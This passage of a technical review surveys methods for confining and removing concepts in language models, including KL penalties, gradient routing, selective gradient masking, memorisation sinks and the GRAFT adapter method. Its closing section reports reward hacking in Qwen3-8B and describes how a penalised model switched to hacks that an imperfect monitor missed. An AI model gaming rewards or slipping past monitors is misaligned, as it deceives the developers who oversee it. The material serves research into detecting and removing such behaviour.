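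Yanagisawa and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics solutions that another model had written in French, and measured how often the tuned model answered English questions in French. They trained for three epochs and varied when the penalty applied, with a maximum weight of 1. The table shows the rate of French answers, averaged over training.

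| When the penalty applied | French answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Before training, the model scored 29.3% on mathematics, and a language classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers French, some of them wrongly. When the penalty applied only in the first epoch, the model then trained for two more epochs on French solutions without it, yet still rarely answered English questions in French. The average French rate over all three epochs understates the later rate because it includes the first, when the penalty was active. But if the rate in the first epoch was 5.5% and the measurements were evenly spaced, the average for the other two was only about 8%. The learning rate stayed constant, so smaller updates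 late in training cannot explain the result.

It is unclear why the effect lasted here and not in Soligo and colleagues' experiment. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested one small model and one stylistic habit, and they acknowledge they have not identified the mechanism. They also tried to transfer misalignment through unrelated training data, but could not do so reliably enough to test the penalty. Early training may commit a model to one of several solutions, and later training may improve that solution without switching to another. That would protect against French answers if the model could keep improving at mathematics in English, but not against general misalignment if, as Soligo and colleagues argue, the general solution is easier to reach and more stable.

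The two experiments show that a behaviour confined by a penalty can either stay confined or spread once the penalty ends, so a model that passes a test immediately after training may fail it after further training. Neither experiment measured where anything was located in the model.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Developers use KL penalties partly because they expect a model that stays close to the original in KL to keep its other abilities. The best-known evidence for this is *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models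 trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less, even though the researchers added no KL penalty.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a toy problem that they could run many times. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to distinguish even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

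| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Activation change (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

Forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, and both predicted it much better than changes inside the network did. Some models forgot little even though their weights changed a lot.

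Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which fully accurate labels were closest in KL to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The correlation alone would not show that keeping KL low reduces forgetting, but this result is good evidence that it does in the toy problem.

In their language models, the same kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), summarises the finding with the 0.96 from the digit network. The relationship was weaker still in a later study of language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning led to less divergence and less forgetting, but the correlation between the two across all its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which gives a straight-line $R^2$ of about 0.27. In some of its comparisons,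 a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting after training on one dataset. On another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative, so models that diverged more sometimes forgot less. There were only six observations for each combination of model and task, too few to establish that the relationship reverses. The results are still a reason to test the abilities one wants to keep rather than rely on KL on the training data.

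The direction of the KL objective may also matter more than the toy results suggest, for a theoretical reason. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which old and new data have separate probability distributions. In this model, minimising reverse KL to a target that contains both distributions keeps the right share of probability on the old data. A penalty computed only on new data has no such target, so the result does not guarantee that it would preserve old abilities.

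A small change in outputs is poor evidence that training changed only a few components. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning kept KL low while changing weights throughout the network. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to the number format used in training, which was too coarse to record many small updates. When they used a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse and performance was the same.

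### Replaying data and freezing weights

Two common alternatives to a KL penalty are replay, which helps preserve the model's old abilities by mixing general examples into the fine-tuning data, and freezing, which keeps chosen weights from changing at all.

Replay is closely related to a KL penalty if the original model writes the examples. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $y$ an answer that it generates. The average loss of the tuned model $p_\theta$ on such answers is

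$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(p_0),$$

where the entropy $H(p_0)$ does not depend on the tuned model. Training on the original model's answers therefore minimises forward KL on those prompts, although each example reveals only the token that the original model happened to choose. A KL penalty uses its probabilities for every token, which gives more information per example.

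Kaczér and colleagues tested this kind of replay by adding harmless prompts with answers from the original model, equal to 5% of the training data. General misalignment fell by 75% to 98% across the four datasets, while misalignment on the training topic stayed within 1% of its unpenalised level or rose slightly. The KL penalty, by contrast, had suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. This replay approximates a KL penalty on harmless prompts, so the difference most likely comes from the choice of texts. The comparison is not exact, because with replay the penalty's effective weight also depended on the amount of added data.

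This helps explain an apparent conflict with Azarbal and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty worked better than replay. They used the same harmless examples for both methods, whereas Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on harmful data and replayed harmless data. The diversity of the replayed examples may also matter. Azarbal and colleagues' main set contained 221 distinct examples, and replaying a more varied safety dataset worked better. Kaczér and colleagues' 5% was about 270 examples from a collection covering many subjects.

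Replay also pulls the model towards the style of the replayed examples when people or other models wrote them. This pull begins immediately, whereas a KL penalty has zero gradient at the start of training. With ordinary replay, 26% of answers to general questions were incoherent after training on security advice, compared with 19% without replay and 2% with the KL penalty. Selecting the replayed examples more carefully lowered the replay figure to 15%. Like a KL penalty, replay doesn't constrain where in the model a concept is located, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs.

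Freezing weights restricts only where fine-tuning can change the model. When the other weights are frozen, any newly learned behaviour must depend on a change in the trainable part. This is the case in CausalDetox and in GRAFT, which trains a removable adapter on a frozen base model. However, an older copy of the concept can remain in the frozen part, and even a few trainable heads can change the outputs enough to damage other abilities. A KL penalty can limit that damage on the sampled texts, so it makes sense to combine it with freezing.

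In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments, freezing early layers, which earlier research had linked to the transfer of hidden preferences, only partly reduced the student models' preference for an animal. The layers left trainable evidently learned part of it, and freezing more layers lowered mathematics accuracy further. The KL penalty with a fading weight achieved a better balance. Across five models, it cut the average rise in the preference from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the gain in mathematics accuracy was 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, lost 7.3 points of its gain.

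## Gradient routing and selective gradient masking during pretraining

CausalDetox and the causal proxy models start from a network that has already learned the concept, so an old copy can remain outside the chosen components. Some researchers avoid this problem by intervening in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They set some components aside at the start and control which weights each text can change. After training, they delete those components and measure what the model has lost. Several groups then train the model again to see how quickly the concept returns. The concepts in these experiments include Spanish, biology, virology and stories about forests, but not toxicity.

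### Which weights an example can change

Training lowers a model's loss by adjusting each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these gradients from the output backwards through the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask to this computation that can differ for every training example. If the output of unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the masked gradient of the loss $L$ is

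$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where the researcher chooses the factors $\alpha$. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so every component still helps to predict every text.

Suppose that on toxic text, the invented head A adds $a$ and the invented head B adds $b$. Both values start at 0, and their sum should be 2. With the loss $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$, the gradient is $a+b-2$ for both heads, so ordinary training changes $a$ and $b$ equally.

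| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Total after deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From scratch, toxic text updates only A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but half of the toxic text has no label and updates both | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Finished model with $a=b=1$, toxic text updates only A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the model already gives the right total, so the gradient is zero and masking it has no effect. Routing can control where a model learns something new, but it does not move what the model already knows, which is the main reason to apply it from the start of training.

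### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned routing into a three-step procedure for removing a capability:

1. Expand: add randomly initialised neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on everything, but on selected tokens of the unwanted text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. The rate can even be negative, which would train the original neurons to predict those tokens badly.
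3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the wanted text to repair the damage.

"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" tests its method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The "forget" set of unwanted text is every story with a word such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the data, and the "retain" set is the rest. The number of forest stories with a label varies between runs, and those without one are treated as retain data.

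One comparison was data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled forest stories. Another was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text. To test whether removal persisted, Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forest stories.

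When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, while retraining undid most of RMU's effect. Routing gave a higher loss on forest stories than RMU after retraining, but it had also made the model worse in general, and the two methods were about equal after correcting for this. When some labels were missing, routing worked better than both filtering and RMU, before and after retraining. Routing also raised the loss on ordinary stories, and the increase was larger when the researchers routed more text.

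They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text and then retrained it on two examples from WMDP-bio, a collection of text about hazardous biology. The table gives the loss on new text at each stage, with the change from the original model in brackets.

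| Test text | Original | Neurons deleted | Repaired and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| WMDP-bio without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The second row is good evidence that routing a few tokens affected the wider topic, because the loss also rose on words the researchers had not routed. But deleting the neurons at first harmed general text more than virology, so the rest of the network depended on them for ordinary language. Virology was harmed more only after the repair, with perplexity up 20% on virology and 3% on general text. Retraining on two examples is also a very mild test.

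### Absorption

Routing is useful mainly because it also works on unlabelled text, since a developer could simply filter out labelled text. This depends on what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples to update the components already set aside for the concept. In their explanation, labelled examples first create useful features in those components. These features also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves a smaller error for the other components to learn from.

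The third row of the invented example shows a simple version of this. Half of the toxic text could update B, but A was also active on that text and supplied part of the answer, so B reached only 0.67. If A had been switched off on unlabelled text, B would have had to learn the full 2. A model trained with the labelled half filtered out would also reach 2, given enough training.

A comparison with DEMix layers on the forest stories supports this explanation. These layers give each kind of text its own MLP block, and only that block runs for that text. The block for forest stories never ran on unlabelled ones, so it could not absorb them. Deleting it raised the loss on forest stories only when every story had a label.

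Absorption can also extend to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and, in 13 layers, let gradients from positions predicting the token "California" pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these. Adding a number to the coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. These results show that the coordinate represented the topic and could make the model write about it, but not that the rest of the network had stopped representing it.

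They tested that second point on a much smaller network, which compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. Then they trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about them. Without routing, a network trained on only one group of digits could also rebuild the other group.

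### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as forget parameters and treats the others as retain parameters. The training text falls into three groups, and SGTM handles each differently:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
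|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | whole model | retain gradients set to zero | change | stay fixed |
| Unlabelled | whole model | normal | change | change |
| Labelled as wanted | forget parameters set to zero | normal | stay fixed | change |

The first row puts the concept in the forget parameters, and the second allows absorption. The third trains the model to work without the forget parameters, so deleting them later should do less damage.

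SGTM also masks a different kind of gradient from the original method, which masks gradients at the activations, the values that neurons or heads output. An MLP block has one weight matrix that computes its neurons' activations and another that writes them back to the residual stream. Masking the gradient at a retain neuron's activation protects its weights in the first matrix but not in the second, so unwanted text can still change what the neuron writes. It also stops the gradient from passing through that neuron to earlier layers, so the gradient that even the forget parameters in those layers receive no longer reflects their full effect on the output.

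On unwanted text, SGTM instead computes every gradient normally, then sets the retain parameters' gradients to zero just before updating the weights. This leaves the retain parameters unchanged while the forget parameters still learn from the full error.

### Spanish in a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted concept. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. They then removed the labels from different shares of the Spanish text.

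To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the network, they also trained ordinary models on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish. This showed how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model read}}.$$

When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted its forget parameters, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, is 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

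These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting components can make a model assign very small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still represents Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results by training one adjustment per token after deletion, but they calculated leakage without the correction. Leakage also measures only what the model still expresses, and further training might recover more.

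Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that localisation improves with scale. The larger models also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause. The trend is still encouraging because all the models had the same number of forget components per layer, so they made up a smaller share of the larger models.

To look for absorption directly, the researchers took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, gave it test stories without masking, and compared gradient sizes. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters. This supports absorption in a model that has already localised the concept, but does not show how localisation develops when labels are missing from the start. The retain parameters received gradients of similar size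 from both languages, so the low leakage must also depend on the direction of the updates, which the researchers did not analyse.

Spanish is probably easier to separate than toxicity, since most Spanish words don't occur in English text, while toxic and polite writing share a grammar and most of their vocabulary. The researchers also removed labels at random, whereas toxicity classifiers miss implied hatred more often than insults. The forget components might therefore absorb insults well but leave implied hatred in the rest of the model.

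### Biology in a Wikipedia model

A second experiment used a more realistic concept and real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and treated biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, as unwanted. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied one topic per article, so articles on other topics could still contain biology. They set aside one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

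The paper compares SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the paper estimates how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In the table, a penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would need only 1% of its training computation to do as well.

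| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper). The filters' penalties were negative because their models used the saved computation to train on other articles, so the gap between SGTM and the weak filter is larger than 5%.

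The original gradient routing did much worse on the same task. By the end of training, its losses on biology and on other subjects roughly matched those of the weak-filter model after 20% of training. SGTM also gave a better trade-off than filtering when the researchers removed articles on military topics instead of biology.

A model may have a high loss on biology after deletion because it never learned much biology, so the high loss alone doesn't prove that biology was in the forget parameters. Shilov and colleagues checked this by testing the model before deletion, when the biology penalty was already 85%. Much of the final 99% penalty was therefore there because the model hadn't learned biology well, perhaps because so few weights could learn from the biology articles.

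They then reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also update the word embeddings and the matrices that write MLP outputs to the residual stream. Before deletion, the model had a 30% penalty on biology and almost no loss on other subjects. Deletion raised the biology penalty to 88%. This is the paper's clearest evidence of concentration, because it compares the same model with and without the chosen components. A developer who wants to monitor or steer a concept needs a version like this, in which the full model learns the concept.

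Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to become harder in large models, citing data-poisoning research in which a roughly constant number of harmful examples could influence models of different sizes. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can withstand noisy labels given enough pretraining compute. SGTM's advantage over filtering in models of 64 and 254 million parameters therefore may not carry over to much larger ones.

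### Relearning biology

To test whether the removal persisted, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until each model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Removal method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
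| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model to relearn the subject, or about two thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set. It was trained on all the biology articles, yet it relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models, which were trained on none of the articles labelled as biology. This similarity is stronger evidence than the seven-fold difference, because RMU was already known to be easy to reverse.

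SGTM had also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, and a damaged model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the test in an appendix with filtered models from earlier in training, whose loss on general knowledge was close to SGTM's. SGTM now reached the target in about as many steps as the weak-filter model, and was ahead of the strict-filter model only for roughly the first 100 steps. General damage thus does not explain most of the slow relearning, but the evidence that SGTM matches strict filtering is weaker than it first appeared.

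In that comparison, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, and then the two converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some biology knowledge only superficially. All of these results use loss as a proxy for ability because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge.

The relearning test measures the persistence of removal but not of location, because the researchers deleted the forget parameters before any further training.

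### When masking gradients backfires

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, got much worse results from masking gradients. They wanted to separate a model's verbatim memory of repeated texts, which is a privacy and copyright risk, from its general language ability. They trained a model of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In each MLP block, the repeated stories could update only a set of memorisation neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining, general neurons.

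The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a much higher loss on new stories, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the memorisation neurons raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. Suppose a correct prediction on ordinary text needs a total of 1, and the memorisation neurons happen to contribute 0.3. The mask prevents ordinary text from changing this contribution, but the general neurons train while it is present, so they learn to add only 0.7. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves the total 0.3 too low.

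The paper proves a version of this for a simplified linear network. Let $f_d$ be the network after deletion, and $\hat f$ one that never saw the repeated example. With learning rate $\gamma$ and $N$ training steps since the memorisation weights last changed,

$$\lVert f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert \;\geq\; N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $c$ measures how similar the examples are to each other. The main text summarises this as damage that grows in proportion to $N$. However, the full bound rises only until $N$ is about $1/\gamma$ and then shrinks towards zero. In the example above, the damage grows while the general neurons adjust and then levels off at 0.3. The theorem explains why deletion does harm, but it does not guarantee that the harm keeps growing.

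### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy controls which neurons are active, without changing the gradients. In their small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared, so they are active on every text and learn from it. The other 30% form a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each text has an identification number that activates the same subset of the pool, normally 30% of it, whenever the text appears. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

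The method relies on general patterns being reinforced by many texts, and a text's exact wording only by that text. Training on other texts therefore maintains the general patterns in the shared neurons but tends to erase the exact wording from them. The sinks for a text are inactive most of the time, which protects their memory of it. Once they predict the text well, its later repetitions leave less error for the shared neurons to learn from. Because any particular sink is usually off, the shared neurons also learn not to depend on it.

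With its sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model had a loss near zero, while the model without its sinks had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some of the memory remained in the shared neurons.

The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on general web text with a small share of repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without harming general performance. In the small experiments, the method still worked when 10% of repetitions had wrong identification numbers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. They also report no relearning test, so it is unknown how long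 the removal would last.

### Why the two findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict with SGTM arises because the studies tested different methods. Ghosal and colleagues largely followed the original gradient routing, which Shilov and colleagues also found to hurt model performance. Ghosal and colleagues' version was stricter in one respect, because no text could update both groups of neurons. In SGTM, unlabelled text can update both, and 90% of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia experiment were unlabelled.

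SGTM also switches off the forget parameters on text labelled as wanted. In the co-adaptation example, the general neurons would then sometimes have to reach the total of 1 by themselves, so they could not settle at 0.7. Memorisation sinks do something similar by leaving most of the pool inactive on any given text. Both methods change the forward pass to address co-adaptation, which is a weakness of masking gradients alone.

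The concepts also differ. The repeated stories made up 39% of all the stories the model read and were the same kind of text as the test stories, so keeping them from the general neurons withheld much of the most relevant training material. Biology was only 3.7% of Wikipedia, and most other articles do not depend on it. SGTM also had a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment, which do overlap with biology.

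Neither paper's experiments distinguish between these explanations. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant of SGTM that they describe as close to memorisation sinks, in which unwanted text could also update the attention heads and the second MLP matrix. This variant harmed other subjects less but gave a worse overall trade-off than SGTM and both filters. The result is weak evidence against memorisation sinks, because the variant used one fixed group of neurons for all biology articles, whereas memorisation sinks use a separate subset for each text.

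Toxicity seems closer to the repeated stories than to Spanish, because a model also learns ordinary grammar, slang and facts from toxic text. Blocking most of the network from learning from this text could remove that useful training along with the toxicity. A method that lets shared components learn from the same text may work better for such a concept, provided they don't learn the toxicity too.

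### Adapters added after pretraining

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the routing has to happen during pretraining. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every MLP block for each risky subject. On virology text, for example, the model uses both the general weights and the virology neurons to make predictions, but training often updates only the virology neurons. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random group so that the model works well whichever groups a developer later keeps.

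One comparison used LoRA, a common type of adapter. The researchers pretrained a model on filtered data and then fine-tuned adapters on the risky subjects. In models with 800 million parameters, deleting GRAM's neurons or the LoRA adapters removed knowledge of the subjects nearly as well as never training on them. Both methods also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, which removes knowledge after ordinary training, recovered that knowledge almost completely.

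This result matters for localisation by fine-tuning because the adapters learned their subjects only after pretraining and still contained them well. Containment seems to depend on whether the base model has already learned the concept. For toxicity, a developer would first need a base model that had learned very little of it, which is hard to obtain. GRAM worked better than LoRA when several modules were active together, since its modules did not harm each other, and it isolated the subjects better when half of the training data had no labels.

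Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and malicious fine-tuning recovered less of the gap. The larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. By contrast, in the search for toxic heads in ordinary models, intervening on a few heads had little effect at 70 billion parameters. Training can apparently create a degree of concentration that larger models don't develop by themselves, at least up to 5 billion parameters.

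These models only predict text, and Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) introduces GRAFT, which applies routing later, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

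## GRAFT: routing unwanted behaviour into a removable adapter during fine-tuning

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) applies gradient routing to a behaviour that an already trained model picks up during reinforcement learning. Jake Ward, Shawn Hu and colleagues introduced the method in October 2026 in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In their main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model cheated on tasks in up to 38% of attempts with both of its adapters in place, and in 1.6% after the researchers removed one. The experiment didn't test toxicity, but it includes the before-and-after comparison that CausalDetox lacks.

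### Reward hacking and imperfect monitors

Reward hacking means earning a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task as the developer intended. A developer can discourage it by running a monitor, a program that flags attempts containing hacks, and then lowering the reward for those attempts or dropping them from training. If the monitor misses some kinds of hack, those still earn the full reward, and the model may learn them instead.

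GRAFT does not change the reward and uses the monitor only to decide which weights each attempt can update. Since flagged hacks still earn their full reward, the model has no particular incentive to switch to hacks that the monitor misses.

### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT freezes the base model and adds two small adapters to every MLP block, a retain adapter $g_R$ and a forget adapter $g_F$. For an input $x$, the block now computes

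$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x).$$

In the eight-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together add about 0.7% to the model's parameters. Their output weights start at zero, so the adapters have no effect before training.

Every training step combines attempts at the target task with attempts at a separate "anchor" task, which the model performs without the forget adapter:

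| Attempt | Active adapters | Retain update | Forget update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task, not flagged | both | normal | normal |
| Target task, flagged | both | none | doubled |
| Anchor task | retain only | normal | none |

If $U$, $F$ and $A$ are the unflagged, flagged and anchor attempts, $N$ is their total number and $\ell$ is the loss on one attempt, the gradients are

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\Big[\sum_{U}\ell + \sum_{A}\ell\Big], \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\Big[\sum_{U}\ell + 2\sum_{F}\ell\Big].$$

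The factor of 2 compensates for the missing retain update. Without the factor, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a kind of penalty. Adam, the usual optimiser, would partly cancel the factor because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. GRAFT therefore computes that estimate from the gradients as they would be without routing.

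GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average reward used to score the others. The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at one problem and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose two flagged hacks and an honest solution each get a reward of 1, and an unflagged failure gets 0. The average is 0.75, so the two unflagged attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. Only these two update the retain adapter, so training would mostly make it less likely to repeat what the model just did. Averaging the unflagged attempts alone gives +0.5 and −0.5.

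Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localised behaviour less well than these added neurons. They attribute this to two LoRA adapters both adjusting the same weight matrix $W$. In the limiting case where each adapter can be any matrix, the model uses $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and the loss depends only on this sum. Every unflagged attempt therefore changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ identically, so they tend to learn the same things. Separate neurons compute their own activations, so their gradients can differ.

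After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the frozen model with the retain adapter.

### Reward hacking in Qwen3-8B

In the main experiment, the model wrote code to solve an arithmetic puzzle. Several kinds of hack could earn full reward, and the monitor flagged every instance of one kind and none of the others. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that included some hacks, so that it would hack occasionally from the start. All comparisons below start with this fine-tuned model.

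| Model | Reward hacking | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | – |
| Reward penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% | 3 |
| GRAFT without routing, forget adapter removed | about 22% | 3 |
| GRAFT, both adapters | up to 38% | 8 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% | 8 |

The penalised model had stopped using the kind of hack that the monitor flags, so a developer who could measure only that kind would have thought the model never hacked. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results.

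"GRAFT without routing" is the most informative comparison because it uses the same two adapters and learning rate, but updates both adapters on every attempt at the target task. After the forget adapter is removed, the model still hacks on 22% of attempts. The low rate after GRAFT therefore comes from the routing and not simply from deleting half of the newly trained weights.

The researchers measured legitimate skill on a version of the puzzle in which hacking is impossible. According to the main text, the deployed GRAFT model scored about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model. The averages in an appendix table are 79.2% for the GRAFT model and 60.2% for the starting model, a difference of 19 points. By either figure, the model had learned the intended task and could still do it after the forget adapter was removed.

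GRAFT's advantage over other methods depends on the environment. Inoculation prompting, one alternative, instructs the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. In the main experiment, it reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and the trained model solved fewer puzzles, although the researchers had not tuned its learning rate separately. When they changed the environment so that only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

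### How much of the behaviour is in the forget adapter?

Ward and colleagues tested the trained model with both adapters, with only the retain adapter (an ablation test), and with only the forget adapter (a sufficiency test).

They also tested the puzzle-trained model on two sets of programming problems, both adapted to allow hacks. The table shows average hack rates, except for the 38%, which is a maximum and counts only the kind of hack the monitor detects.

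| Test | Starting model | Both adapters | Retain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzle | 4.7% | up to 38% | 1.6% |
| LeetCode problems | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| HumanEval problems | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

On all three tests, removing the forget adapter brought hacking down to the starting model's rate or lower. Removal did not lower task performance on HumanEval and LeetCode, so general damage to the model cannot explain the fall in hacking. The researchers plot the forget-only results over training and conclude that hacking was entirely localised to the forget adapter by the end. Together with the no-routing comparison, these results are better evidence of concentration than any experiment on toxicity provides.

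However, the forget adapter probably contains a learned tendency to hack rather than the ability to hack. The frozen model could already write code and occasionally hacked, so the adapter may do little more than make it hack more often. Removing the adapter would then remove the learned tendency but leave the ability intact.

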